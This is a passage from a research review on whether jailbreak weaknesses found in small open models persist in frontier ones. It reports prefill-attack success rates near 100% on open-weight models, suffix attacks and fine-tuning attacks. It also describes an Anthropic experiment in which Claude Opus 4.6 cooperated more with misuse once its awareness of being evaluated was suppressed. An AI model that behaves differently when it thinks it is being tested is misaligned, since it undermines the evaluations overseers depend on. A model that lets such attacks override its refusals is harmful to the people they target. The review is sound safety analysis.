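### From small open models to current frontier models

Most of the models in these studies have between 2 and 14 billion weights, and several were a year or two old at the time. There is direct evidence about prefilling from much larger models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (February 2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 50 downloadable models from six developers, including a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion weights. They used 179 plainly harmful requests and 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each. They counted an answer as harmful only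 if two automatic judges both rated it harmful.

The most effective single kind of prefilled opening succeeded on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% with Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. When an attacker could try all 115 openings, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every recent model. The most resistant, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, still gave harmful answers to 75% of requests. Repeated attempts alone would raise any success rate, but with 115 attempts and no prefilling, most models gave harmful answers to far fewer requests. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, still giving harmful answers to 83%.

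Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones, and in one family of reasoning models they were less safe. The weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues measured in Llama 2 and Gemma in 2024 was evidently still present in the strongest open models of early 2026.

There is less evidence for the internal findings in larger models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion weights, but Nguyen, Dras and Naseem say it is an open question whether their own results hold at larger sizes. Newer training can also remove the failure that a study set out to explain. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, with no defense added, answered only 5.8% of the plain StrongREJECT requests, compared with 37% to 49% for the DeepSeek models. Suffix attacks still worked on it 43.5% of the time.

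#### Commercial models

Models that run only on a company's servers are harder to compare. Struppek and colleagues point out that their developers can filter requests and answers as well as train the model to refuse. Anthropic, for instance, deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. An outsider who tests such a product measures the model and its protections together, and can't tell from a refusal which of them produced it.

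Companies can also stop accepting prefilled answers, an attack that worked well against Claude Sonnet 4 in the *Any-Depth Alignment* tests. By April 2026, Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accepted them, according to release notes from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). This blocks the attack for outside users, but it also removes the simplest test of whether a model's refusals have become deeper. The change doesn't show how Claude would behave if someone at Anthropic forced the opening of its answer.

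Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. Outsiders can test its effects only where a company sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, and the result then depends on how the company screens the training data. The developer can run the test directly on the weights. People outside the companies largely don't know how the newest commercial models would do on this test. Figures from 8-billion-weight models are a poor guide because their safety training isn't comparable in amount or kind.

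Developers can also run experiments like Jiang and colleagues' on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes one. Anthropic inhibited the internal representations associated with the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. The model then cooperated modestly more often with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and other results changed little. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 might be somewhat more likely to take part in misuse in real use than its evaluations suggested. This is a small audit gap in a commercial model that nobody built to have one, though it concerns whether the model notices a test rather than how deep its refusals go.
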